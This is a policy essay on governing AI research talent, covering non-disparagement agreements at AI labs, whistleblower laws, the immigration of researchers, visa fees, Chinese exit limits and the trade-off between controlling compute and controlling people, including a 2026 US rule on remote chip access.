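Exit agreements may prevent researchers from explaining why they left a company. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, refused, though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the terms, released most former employees from them and said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat to the shares.

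The terms were powerful because so much of an AI researcher's pay is in shares. Their effect was also hard to see, since outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they had no concerns or because they had signed. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to give up such agreements and to let staff raise concerns about risk with the public.

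DeepMind had a similar dispute two years later. Two of its researchers resigned in October 2026 over Google's military work. Colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts and found a lifelong ban on criticising the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that Google has dropped the restriction for new hires but not changed existing contracts. Google says it does not apply the clause to former employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

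InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), citing the Washington Post, notes that it is unclear whether Google could enforce the clause. But a clause can deter people even if no court would uphold it. In a 2014 survey, Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara found that non-competes were about as common in US states that don't enforce them as in states that do. If Google really doesn't intend to use the clause against people who leave, it would lose nothing by removing it from every contract.

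Whistleblower laws override some of these terms. Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any agreement that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can include a warning about a danger to health or safety. The act sets much stricter conditions for going to the press than for telling an employer or a regulator. The European Union's AI Act extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it.

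California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, so it may not cover a star researcher who designs training runs. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more employees and prevent companies from using contracts to waive employees' rights.

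These laws mainly protect people who report specific dangers or violations to officials. They give much less protection to a researcher who tells a newspaper that her old lab is moving too fast, although people outside the labs often learn of disputes from such public warnings.

Someone who wants capability to spread quickly should favor adopting California's ban on non-competes everywhere, along with limits on garden leave. Someone who wants the leading lab to keep a longer lead has a reason to support short, paid restrictions on the few people who know its most valuable training methods, but only if other countries' labs face the same limits and the leader will use the time for safety. Someone who mainly wants staff to be able to resist a reckless employer should support the freedom both to leave and to speak, even if some secrets leak. All three could agree to end lifelong bans on criticism,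 because a former employee can say that a lab rushed its safety tests without revealing how it trains its models.

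## Immigration and the location of talent

A refused visa can keep a researcher out of all of a country's labs, while a non-compete can delay her move to a rival by months. How much the country gains by admitting her depends partly on whether she adds to what local researchers produce or takes jobs and resources from them.

### Where leading researchers come from and work

Most figures on the origins of AI researchers come from papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the field's top conferences. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, sampled 675 authors from the 2019 conference through its MacroPolo project and used the country of each author's first degree as a rough sign of origin. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, report that 29% of these authors came from China, 20% from the United States and 17% from Europe. But 59% worked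 at American institutions and only 11% at Chinese ones. When the institute repeated the study for 2022, nearly half the authors came from China. The share working at American institutions had fallen to 42%, and the share at Chinese ones had risen to 28%.

People still quote the 2022 figures as if they were current. The figures also describe good researchers more than stars, since NeurIPS accepts about a fifth of submissions, and they miss many people who work for companies. Akcigit and colleagues found that 68% of AI researchers in the United States worked in industry by 2019, though industry produced only about a third of AI papers. Their census data, which record where people were born, show the same dependence on immigration. Between 2001 and 2019, the American-born share of AI researchers in industry fell by 5.5 percentage points, almost entirely because the shares from China and India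 rose.

Sheehan and Zhuang also tracked the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who came from China and worked in the United States. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. American institutions therefore lost about 2.3% of the group a year, despite visa delays, investigations of Chinese scientists and a pandemic. Because the group is only 100 people, the true share who stayed could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%.

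Among NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China, the share working in China rose from roughly a third in 2019 to 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025. The share could have risen this much even if emigration held steady. If 100 such authors go abroad every year while the number working at home grows from 50 to 200, the share at home rises from a third to two-thirds. Research in China has grown very fast. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), authors based there led 40% of the articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, double the 2020 figure. Sheehan and Zhuang suspect that fewer people are also leaving, but the percentages alone can't show this.

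Figures on returning scientists need similar care. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* cites a Stanford study in which the number of scientists of all kinds returning to China each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, but the number of Chinese scientists abroad also grew a lot in those years. Researchers at the Hoover Institution traced 356 people credited on DeepSeek's main papers and found that most of those who had trained in the United States had returned to China. This is weak evidence about American-trained researchers in general, because nearly everyone who writes papers for a company in China will live there. More usefully, the researchers found that over half of the 356 had never had an affiliation outside China, so a country can evidently staff a lab near the frontier mostly with people it trained itself.

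Counting people can miss the most important moves. Only ten of the 100 left, but one of them was Yang Zhilin, who went home to China after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese lab that makes the Kimi models.

### German chemists and Soviet mathematicians

The Nazi expulsions that damaged German universities also sent scientists to the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) identified 93 chemists dismissed from German and Austrian universities between 1933 and 1941, 26 of whom later worked in America. They then looked at 166 technology classes in which chemists from those universities held American patents, and compared the 60 classes in which the émigrés had patents with the other 106.

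The three economists counted patents by American inventors, excluding those by the émigrés. Patenting in the émigré classes and the comparison classes had followed similar paths until 1933. After that, the average rose from 149 to 287 patents a year in the émigré classes, but only from 218 to 249 in the comparison classes. After accounting for other differences, such as the age of each class, the economists estimated the gain at about 75 patents per class per year, or 31%.

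The émigrés might have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. To test this, the economists used the fields where the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when hardly any could have been planning an American career. The estimate rose to 71%, perhaps because prejudice had kept émigrés out of some of the most promising work. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, rejected Carl Neuberg, often called the father of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

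Even the lower estimate seems too large for 26 people to have produced. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes is about 4,500, or more than 170 for every émigré professor. Some patents belong to several classes, which inflates the total, but the more important reason is probably that other refugees helped. Moser and colleagues found that younger German chemists, who had not yet become professors, worked in the same fields. The result is good evidence that a wave of skilled refugees increased American invention, but much weaker evidence of what each star contributed.

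The gain came from new inventors, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Americans who already worked in these fields did not become more productive. The émigrés' collaborators, and their collaborators' collaborators, also patented much more. The effect built slowly and was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s.

Soviet mathematicians who emigrated to the United States had a less beneficial effect on their American colleagues. Soviet and American mathematics had developed almost separately for decades and had different strengths. In the late 1980s, Soviet authors published 1.4 papers for each American one on integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran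 used these differences to compare Americans whose fields overlapped heavily with Soviet work and those whose fields did not.

The newcomers were exceptionally good mathematicians, and between 1992 and 2008 the average émigré published 20 more papers than the average American. Some colleagues were delighted. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, asked a Soviet visitor for help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. But Americans whose fields overlapped most with Soviet work became less productive and less likely to write an outstanding paper. More of them moved to weaker institutions or stopped publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the lost output, and Borjas and Doran found no sign that the émigrés greatly enlarged American mathematics as a whole.

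The gains to students also largely cancelled out. Students of the émigrés did better over their careers than others at the same universities, but students of Americans who worked on Soviet-style topics did worse, and their losses were larger.

### Why the results differ

Universities had a limited number of posts for mathematicians. In the 1991–92 hiring season, people from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13% of new faculty jobs, and 12% of Americans with new mathematics doctorates were unemployed. Journal space was also limited. Chemistry had more room to grow, because companies could hire more chemists and the patent office doesn't limit the number of patents.

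The two studies also disagree less than they appear to. Neither found that established local researchers gained, and Moser and colleagues would have reported a much smaller benefit if they had looked only at that group. Counting papers is also a poor way to measure progress when the number of journal pages hardly changes. If a brilliant paper replaces a dull one, mathematics advances but the count stays the same. Counting citations partly solves this problem, but readers' attention is limited too.

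Hiring at frontier labs resembles hiring in chemistry. Even DeepMind was still growing in 2026, so a foreign recruit need not displace a local researcher. Compute is more like journal pages, because space given to a newcomer is taken from someone else. Suppose a lab can run ten large experiments at a time and gives two of them to a newcomer. If 60% of her experiments produce useful results, compared with 40% of those they displaced, she produces 1.2 useful results on average, but the lab gains only 0.4. This crowding should ease as the lab adds chips, which frontier labs do much faster than universities add professorships.

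An immigrant AI researcher probably brings less unfamiliar knowledge than the Soviet mathematicians did, because researchers in Beijing and San Francisco read the same papers and download the same open models. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that Microsoft alone had shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 important papers since 2018. The main exceptions are researchers who know a lab's secrets or have learned to work with far fewer chips.

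For these reasons, immigration is more likely to help frontier labs than to crowd out the people already there, though there will be some competition for compute in the short run. Crowding out is more likely in university departments, where posts are scarcer, as in the mathematics case.

### What visa lotteries can and can't show

Most skilled migrants are not eminent scientists. The main American visa for skilled workers is the H-1B. Companies can get 85,000 new ones a year, allocated by lottery when demand exceeds supply, while universities are exempt from the limit. William Kerr and William Lincoln studied how changes in the national quota affected cities that depended on these workers. According to Moser and colleagues, the study found no significant effect on patenting by people born in the United States.

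Visa lotteries give cleaner evidence because chance decides which applicants win. Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen studied the lotteries for the 2006 and 2007 fiscal years. They found that winning an extra visa had little or no effect on a company's patents, and that the recruit at least partly replaced someone else. Stephen Dimmock, Jiekun Huang and Scott Weisbenner studied only start-ups. They found that those that won a larger share of their applications were more likely to raise outside money and patented more, perhaps because a small company has nobody else who can do the job.

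These averages would easily hide a star's effect. If one recruit in 1,000 led to 50 extra patents and the others led to none, the average would be 0.05 patents per visa, which would be hard to distinguish from zero. The lottery is also a poor test of stars because they often don't need to enter it. The O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability has no annual limit, and the EB-1A green card lets such people apply without an employer. Both accept evidence such as major prizes, influential work and high pay. EB-1 green cards do have annual limits, and applicants born in China or India can face long waits.

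### The $100,000 fee

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas for people outside the United States. A federal judge struck it down on June 8, 2026 as a tax that Congress had never authorised, and on July 24 an appeals court in Boston refused to suspend that ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). As of autumn 2026 the fee was officially still in place, but the government could not collect it. According to the National Law Review, a court in Washington had upheld the fee in December 2025, and an appeal there and a separate case in California were pending. The law firm Fredrikson expects no final decision from the Boston court until 2027.

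The administration extended the fee anyway, to September 2027. Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) explains that the fee does not apply to people who change to an H-1B from another status inside the country, which exempts most foreign students at American universities. Employers can also request a national interest exemption.

A second charge would close most of that gap. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed in August to charge $103,265 for every petition subject to the annual limit, including those for people with advanced American degrees. Most petitions from universities would be exempt. The fee was still a proposal in late September.

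Neither fee would stop a frontier lab from hiring a star. A $100,000 fee is about half a day's pay for someone earning $75 million a year, but more than a quarter of a year's pay for a junior researcher earning $350,000. A start-up hiring 30 people would owe $3 million in fees. The administration says that employers paid the first fee on more than 700 successful petitions, while new H-1B applications at consulates fell by 97%. Employers therefore paid for a few people they badly wanted but avoided the fee in most other cases.

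The administration also points to a rise in better-paid and American-educated applicants. That rise may partly reflect a separate change to the lottery in early 2026, which gave higher-paid applicants a better chance.

The larger risk is that a country may lose future stars before anyone can identify them. If one of 1,000 foreign graduates will become a star and a fee turns away 200 at random, the future star has a one-in-five chance of being turned away. The real chance is probably lower because employers would pay more readily for the most promising graduates, though nobody is very good at identifying them at 25. Universities also use H-1B visas to attract top researchers (Wiseman, 2026, *What to know about Trump's $100,000 fee on H-1B visas*), and they have far less money than the labs to pay such a fee.

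### Recruitment and exit limits in China

Chinese companies are trying to bring researchers home. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou looked for returnees at NeurIPS. One doctoral student at the University of Texas guessed that 30% of the AI researchers around him return to China. That is well above the 10% in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, perhaps because students have fewer ties than established researchers, or because his circle is unusual. In October 2025 China introduced the K visa, which lets young foreign scientists and engineers apply without an employer's invitation.

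Beijing may be limiting departures too. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Other reports said that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. Officials can give such instructions to employers privately, so outsiders can't easily tell how many people the instructions cover or whether they are still in force.

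Exit limits probably protect secrets better than they keep stars productive. They may also deter some Chinese researchers in America from going home, since they might not be able to leave again. American policy also discourages travel. According to the article in The Star, many Chinese researchers say they are wary of leaving the United States in case officials don't let them back in.

### A country's gain and the world's

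When a researcher moves from one country to another, the gap between the two countries changes much more than total output does, as with a move between two labs. Suppose she would do one unit of research a year in Beijing and 1.5 in San Francisco, because she would have more chips there. Moving from Beijing to San Francisco would change the gap by 2.5 units a year but increase the world's output by only half a unit.

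How much the world gains when a researcher emigrates depends heavily on what she would have done at home. The German chemists had lost their posts and could hardly have continued their work there, so nearly everything they achieved abroad was a gain for the world, unless they would have found refuge elsewhere. A Chinese AI researcher who can't get an American visa today may join DeepSeek or Moonshot instead. As those labs improve, the world loses less from a refused visa, but the effect on the balance between the two countries remains large. Chip controls make a researcher's work in China less productive, which increases what the world gains when she leaves.

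It is hard for a government to keep the full benefit of a star researcher it attracts, because companies in other countries can use the researcher's work. Thinking Machines, an American company, refined its Inkling model with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so some of the benefit of Yang's work returned to the country he had left.

There is much less evidence that migration changes safety norms. A researcher who moves from Beijing to San Francisco will work under her new lab's safety framework and California law, and if she later returns, she might take some of those practices with her. But Yang founded Moonshot in early 2023, before any lab had published such a framework, so his career isn't evidence either way. A better test would compare Chinese labs that hired people who had tested dangerous models abroad with similar labs that hired returnees without that experience, and check whether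 the labs' own testing changed afterwards. Travel limits on either side would make such moves rarer and reduce the visits through which testers could teach one another their methods.

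## Governing computing power or governing talent

A government that wants a say in who builds the most powerful AI could control researchers or the chips they need. Visas affect which country a researcher works in, but a government could control researchers much more closely. The United States has so far concentrated on chips, and has restricted exports of advanced ones to China since October 2022.

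### Why chips are easier to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument for controlling chips. It identifies four properties that make an input to AI governable and finds that compute has all of them.

Computing power can be governed partly because others can detect it. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, in a building that may cover several football fields and draw over 100 megawatts. Only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. Whoever holds the chips can also keep others from using them, if necessary by disconnecting them. Inspectors can count the chips and look up how fast each one runs. Finally, very few companies can make them. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines that only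 the Dutch company ASML builds.

Governments usually regulate harmful uses of a product rather than its inputs. Sastry and colleagues think this would not be enough for AI, because someone who steals or downloads a model can run it on fairly little hardware, and officials would struggle to find every copy. Some risks may also arise inside a company before it releases anything. Controlling compute would let a government see and influence who can train large models, and cut off those who break the rules.

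A satellite image of a data centre doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a language model or forecasting the weather. Governments would need operators to report what their customers do, which would reduce those customers' privacy.

### The same tests for people

Sastry and colleagues also scored data, algorithms and talent on the four properties.

| Input | Easy to detect | Easy to withhold | Easy to count | Few suppliers |
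|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |

These scores are judgements about talent in general. Star researchers should be easier to detect than the table suggests, since there are few of them and newspapers report where they work. But a list of famous names would miss important people. In Oettl's study of immunologists, the death of a helpful colleague of average productivity hurt coauthors about as much as the death of a helpful star.

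A government can keep a researcher out of a building or a country, but nobody can take back what she has already told other people. In the 1970s, American officials tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. A government also cannot withhold researchers whom another country trained. China, for example, trained most of DeepSeek's researchers.

Skill is hard to withhold and even harder to measure. A thousand identical chips can do a thousand times as much arithmetic as one, but there is no comparable way to add up researchers' skill. Citation counts favor older people and certain fields, and they miss work that labs keep secret. Researchers also have rights, and Sastry and colleagues accept that privacy and freedom of thought and association rightly limit what a state can do to govern talent.

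### What governing talent would involve

The strictest approach would treat frontier researchers like weapons designers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting insights from the most capable attackers would require government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect such limits to reduce productivity more than guarding a model's weights does. American security clearances are generally open only to citizens, and a frontier lab that adopted that rule would lose many of its best people.

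Limits on publication have a longer history. In 1940 physicists in the United States agreed to withhold papers on uranium fission. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on the subject, and took this as a sign of a secret bomb project. A similar limit on AI research would mainly affect universities, because frontier labs already keep many of their most valuable methods secret.

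A government could also license the people who direct very large training runs, as it licenses pilots and doctors. Regulators would only have to identify who is in charge, not who is a star, and someone who ignored safety rules could lose the licence. Licensing would do little to stop the same person from advising an unlicensed project abroad.

Researchers can also make their own commitments. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and most of the field waited until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, the next year. Sastry and colleagues point to the protests by Google staff that led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. But by 2026 Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Such commitments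 are effective only while most of the people who could do the work keep to them, which is harder in AI because thousands of people work for competing companies.

### Paying weapons scientists to stay

The best-documented attempt to govern talent relied on money. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists, many of whom were barely paid, would sell their skills to countries such as Iran and North Korea. The fear was reasonable, since in 1992 Russian officials stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport as they tried to leave for North Korea.

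The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began paying former weapons scientists for civilian research in 1994. By the early 2010s it had spent over $800 million on projects involving more than 70,000 people, or roughly $12,000 per person. The US Department of Energy ran separate programmes with similar aims.

Some evidence suggests that such grants changed what scientists were willing to do. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists and reported in 2005 that about a fifth would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria. Those with Western grants were less likely to consider it. But the survey doesn't show who would actually have emigrated, and the scientists who won grants may have had better prospects at home even without them.

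Ina Ganguli's 2017 study of a private programme has a stronger design. A foundation funded by George Soros gave about $500 each to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists, chosen by a cutoff based on their publications. Ganguli compared people just above the cutoff with people just below it, who should have been similar. The grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff and made them more likely to stay in science. This is good evidence that small payments can keep people in research during a crisis, but not that they prevent the spread of weapons, since most of these scientists had never built any.

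The official programmes also had trouble finding the right people. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office examined 97 of the Energy Department's projects and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 people paid through them had claimed no weapons experience. Some were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons.

Weapons scientists did not leave en masse, but Russia's own controls and the scientists' families probably also kept many at home. Even one departure could matter a great deal. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported in 2011 that a foreign expert with a long career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. According to press reports, he was a former Soviet scientist, and he denied helping Iran to build a bomb.

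Retention pay would be a poor way to control star AI researchers today. The Moscow centre could influence people with modest sums because those people were poor. Three pay packages like Meta's reported $300 million offers would cost more than everything the centre had spent by the early 2010s. The precedent would become more relevant if many frontier researchers lost their jobs at once, for example if governments halted large training runs. Paying them to work on safety might then be cheap compared with the risk that some would join a secret project.

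### The chip rule of November 2026

Chinese companies have been able to avoid limits on importing American chips by renting them in other countries' data centres. A new US rule, in force since November 19, 2026, is meant to stop this. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, says the rule brings the limits on remote access into line with those on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

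*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the American rule on remote access to advanced chips. Exporters need a licence to send these chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to a company that is based, or whose parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence as well, though American companies operating there can avoid this requirement. The rule also formally abolished an earlier export category for model weights, so American policy now depends even more on controlling hardware.

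"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, they could train DeepSeek's R1 in about five months, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its compute. Training OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI guesses took ten times as much compute, would take more than four years. A Chinese lab could still rent enough compute in one place to train a model that matches a good one from early 2025, but not one close to today's frontier.

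The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a lab might stay just under it at several unconnected sites. Those sites would be useful for experiments but not for a single large training run.

According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. The forecast comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter and was made a week after the rule took effect. It is plausible because Moonshot was already short of chips. In July the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its Kimi K3 model, a decision that Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, attributes to surging demand and a lack of compute.

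The rule could also be a useful test of the case for compute, because it changes how many chips a lab has without directly changing who works there. If Moonshot's progress halves while Yang Zhilin and his team stay, talent evidently did not make up for the missing chips. If the company stays on schedule with models just as strong, talent and better methods can make up for more of the shortage than the case for compute implies. The test would have to compare the strength of the models as well as their release dates, since a lab can release a weaker model on time.

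### Ways around a shortage of chips

Distillation gives a lab some of the benefit of a rival's chips and researchers without hiring anyone. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents to show that Chinese organisations are using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. Reuters warns that this could make the chip limits less effective. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in compute severalfold, which suggests that the limits could lose much of their effectiveness.

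But American companies can resist distillation. The Chinese lab Z.AI (Zhipu AI) planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed that date. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. The chip rule had been in force for only a week, so it can't explain much of the delay so far, though it may push the release into 2027. Controlling access to the best models is therefore a third option, alongside controlling chips and people. The safeguards also complicate the test at Moonshot, because they tightened at about the same time as the chip restrictions.

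Better methods help too. That same week Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size. If so, a more efficient design has made up for some of the missing hardware. But American labs may be able to use similar designs, which would leave the gap as wide as before.

China could also weaken the limits by making its own chips. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) notes that China is working to build up its chip industry. Export limits give Chinese companies more reason to buy local chips, so controls that work well for a few years may help end the concentration of supply they depend on.

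### When chips matter more and when knowledge does

Whether computing power or talent is the better target depends on what a government wants to prevent. It may want to keep a rival from reaching the frontier, or to keep anyone from reaching a particular dangerous capability, wherever the frontier is by then.

Take the rival first. Suppose the leading lab's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, fivefold from more compute and threefold from better methods, as in the earlier estimates. A rival has a tenth as much compute and learns every new method immediately, but a chip rule prevents it from adding any hardware. It starts about ten months behind. Its effective compute then grows only threefold a year, so each year adds this much to its lag:

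1 − ln 3 / ln 15 ≈ 0.59 years, or about seven months

If the rival hires a senior researcher who brings four months of progress, the top of the ordinary range estimated earlier, the chip rule cancels that gain in about seven months, so limits on hiring would then make little difference. This case resembles the frontier Mertens and colleagues describe, where compute accounts for most of the difference in performance. They infer that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute than its competitors.

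A fixed danger is different, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach it. Abiri fears, for example, that AI will help even modestly funded groups to make biological weapons. Suppose that training a model capable of this takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and a chip rule holds a group to 10²⁴. If a rule limits a group to 1/G of the compute it needs, and better methods cut that need h-fold a year, the rule delays the group by:

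ln G / ln h years

If G is 100 and h is 3, the delay is about 4.2 years. If someone leaks a method that cuts the compute needed tenfold, the delay falls to 2.1 years. If h is about 10, as Epoch AI estimates, the delay is two years without the leak and one year with it. To restore the original delay, the government would have to lower its limit tenfold, which would bring many more universities and ordinary businesses under the rule.

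The compute needed for a fixed level of performance can fall very quickly. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the compute behind the smallest model that scored 15% on their test fell about 8,000-fold in a little over two years. Some small models may have been trained with such tests in mind, and a score of 15% is far below a dangerous capability. Still, such a rapid fall is a reason not to rely on a fixed compute limit for long.

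Even in this second case, broad limits on hiring stars would be hard to justify. Methods worth a tenfold gain are rare, and even the Transformer gives a much smaller advantage to someone with few chips. Many good methods are also published. Limits on people make the most sense when a method is secret and has a very large effect. They should then cover everyone who knows the method, including little-known engineers, and exclude stars who don't.

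The choice between governing computing power and governing talent may also matter less as AI takes over more research. Once a lab can use its own chips to run thousands of AI systems as capable researchers, limiting its chips also limits its research talent.

### What each approach costs

Controls on people easily turn into controls on nationalities. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his American security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. Five years later the United States let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme. In trying to protect its secrets, the United States gave a rival one of the field's leading experts, though China might well have built missiles without him.

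The Justice Department's China Initiative, which investigated economic espionage and American researchers' ties to China from 2018 to 2022, seems to have had a similar effect on a larger scale. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published by Yu Xie and colleagues in 2023, 61% said they had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, and most people who think about leaving don't go. Still, American labs depend so much on researchers born in China that even a small rise in departures could harm the country more than losing the secrets such investigations protect.

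The chip rule sorts companies by where they or their parent companies are based, so a Chinese citizen at Anthropic can use the same chips as her colleagues. It still affects many people who have done nothing wrong. A Malaysian or Brazilian company with no connection to China, for example, may now have to wait for an American licence to buy chips.

Both approaches also concentrate power. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues warn in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that governing compute could create new risks to society. Officials who can decide which companies get chips could favor their allies or punish critics, and the largest labs can afford lawyers and compliance staff that a start-up can't. Controls on talent could do more to discourage dissent. If researchers needed a clearance to work on frontier models, those who disagreed with their government or employer would risk their careers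 by speaking out, and the staff protests and public warnings described earlier would become rarer.

Governments could reduce these drawbacks by setting compute thresholds high enough to exempt universities and by letting an independent body hear appeals against refused licences. Any limits on people could apply only to those who know a specific secret method, regardless of nationality, and end when that method becomes public.
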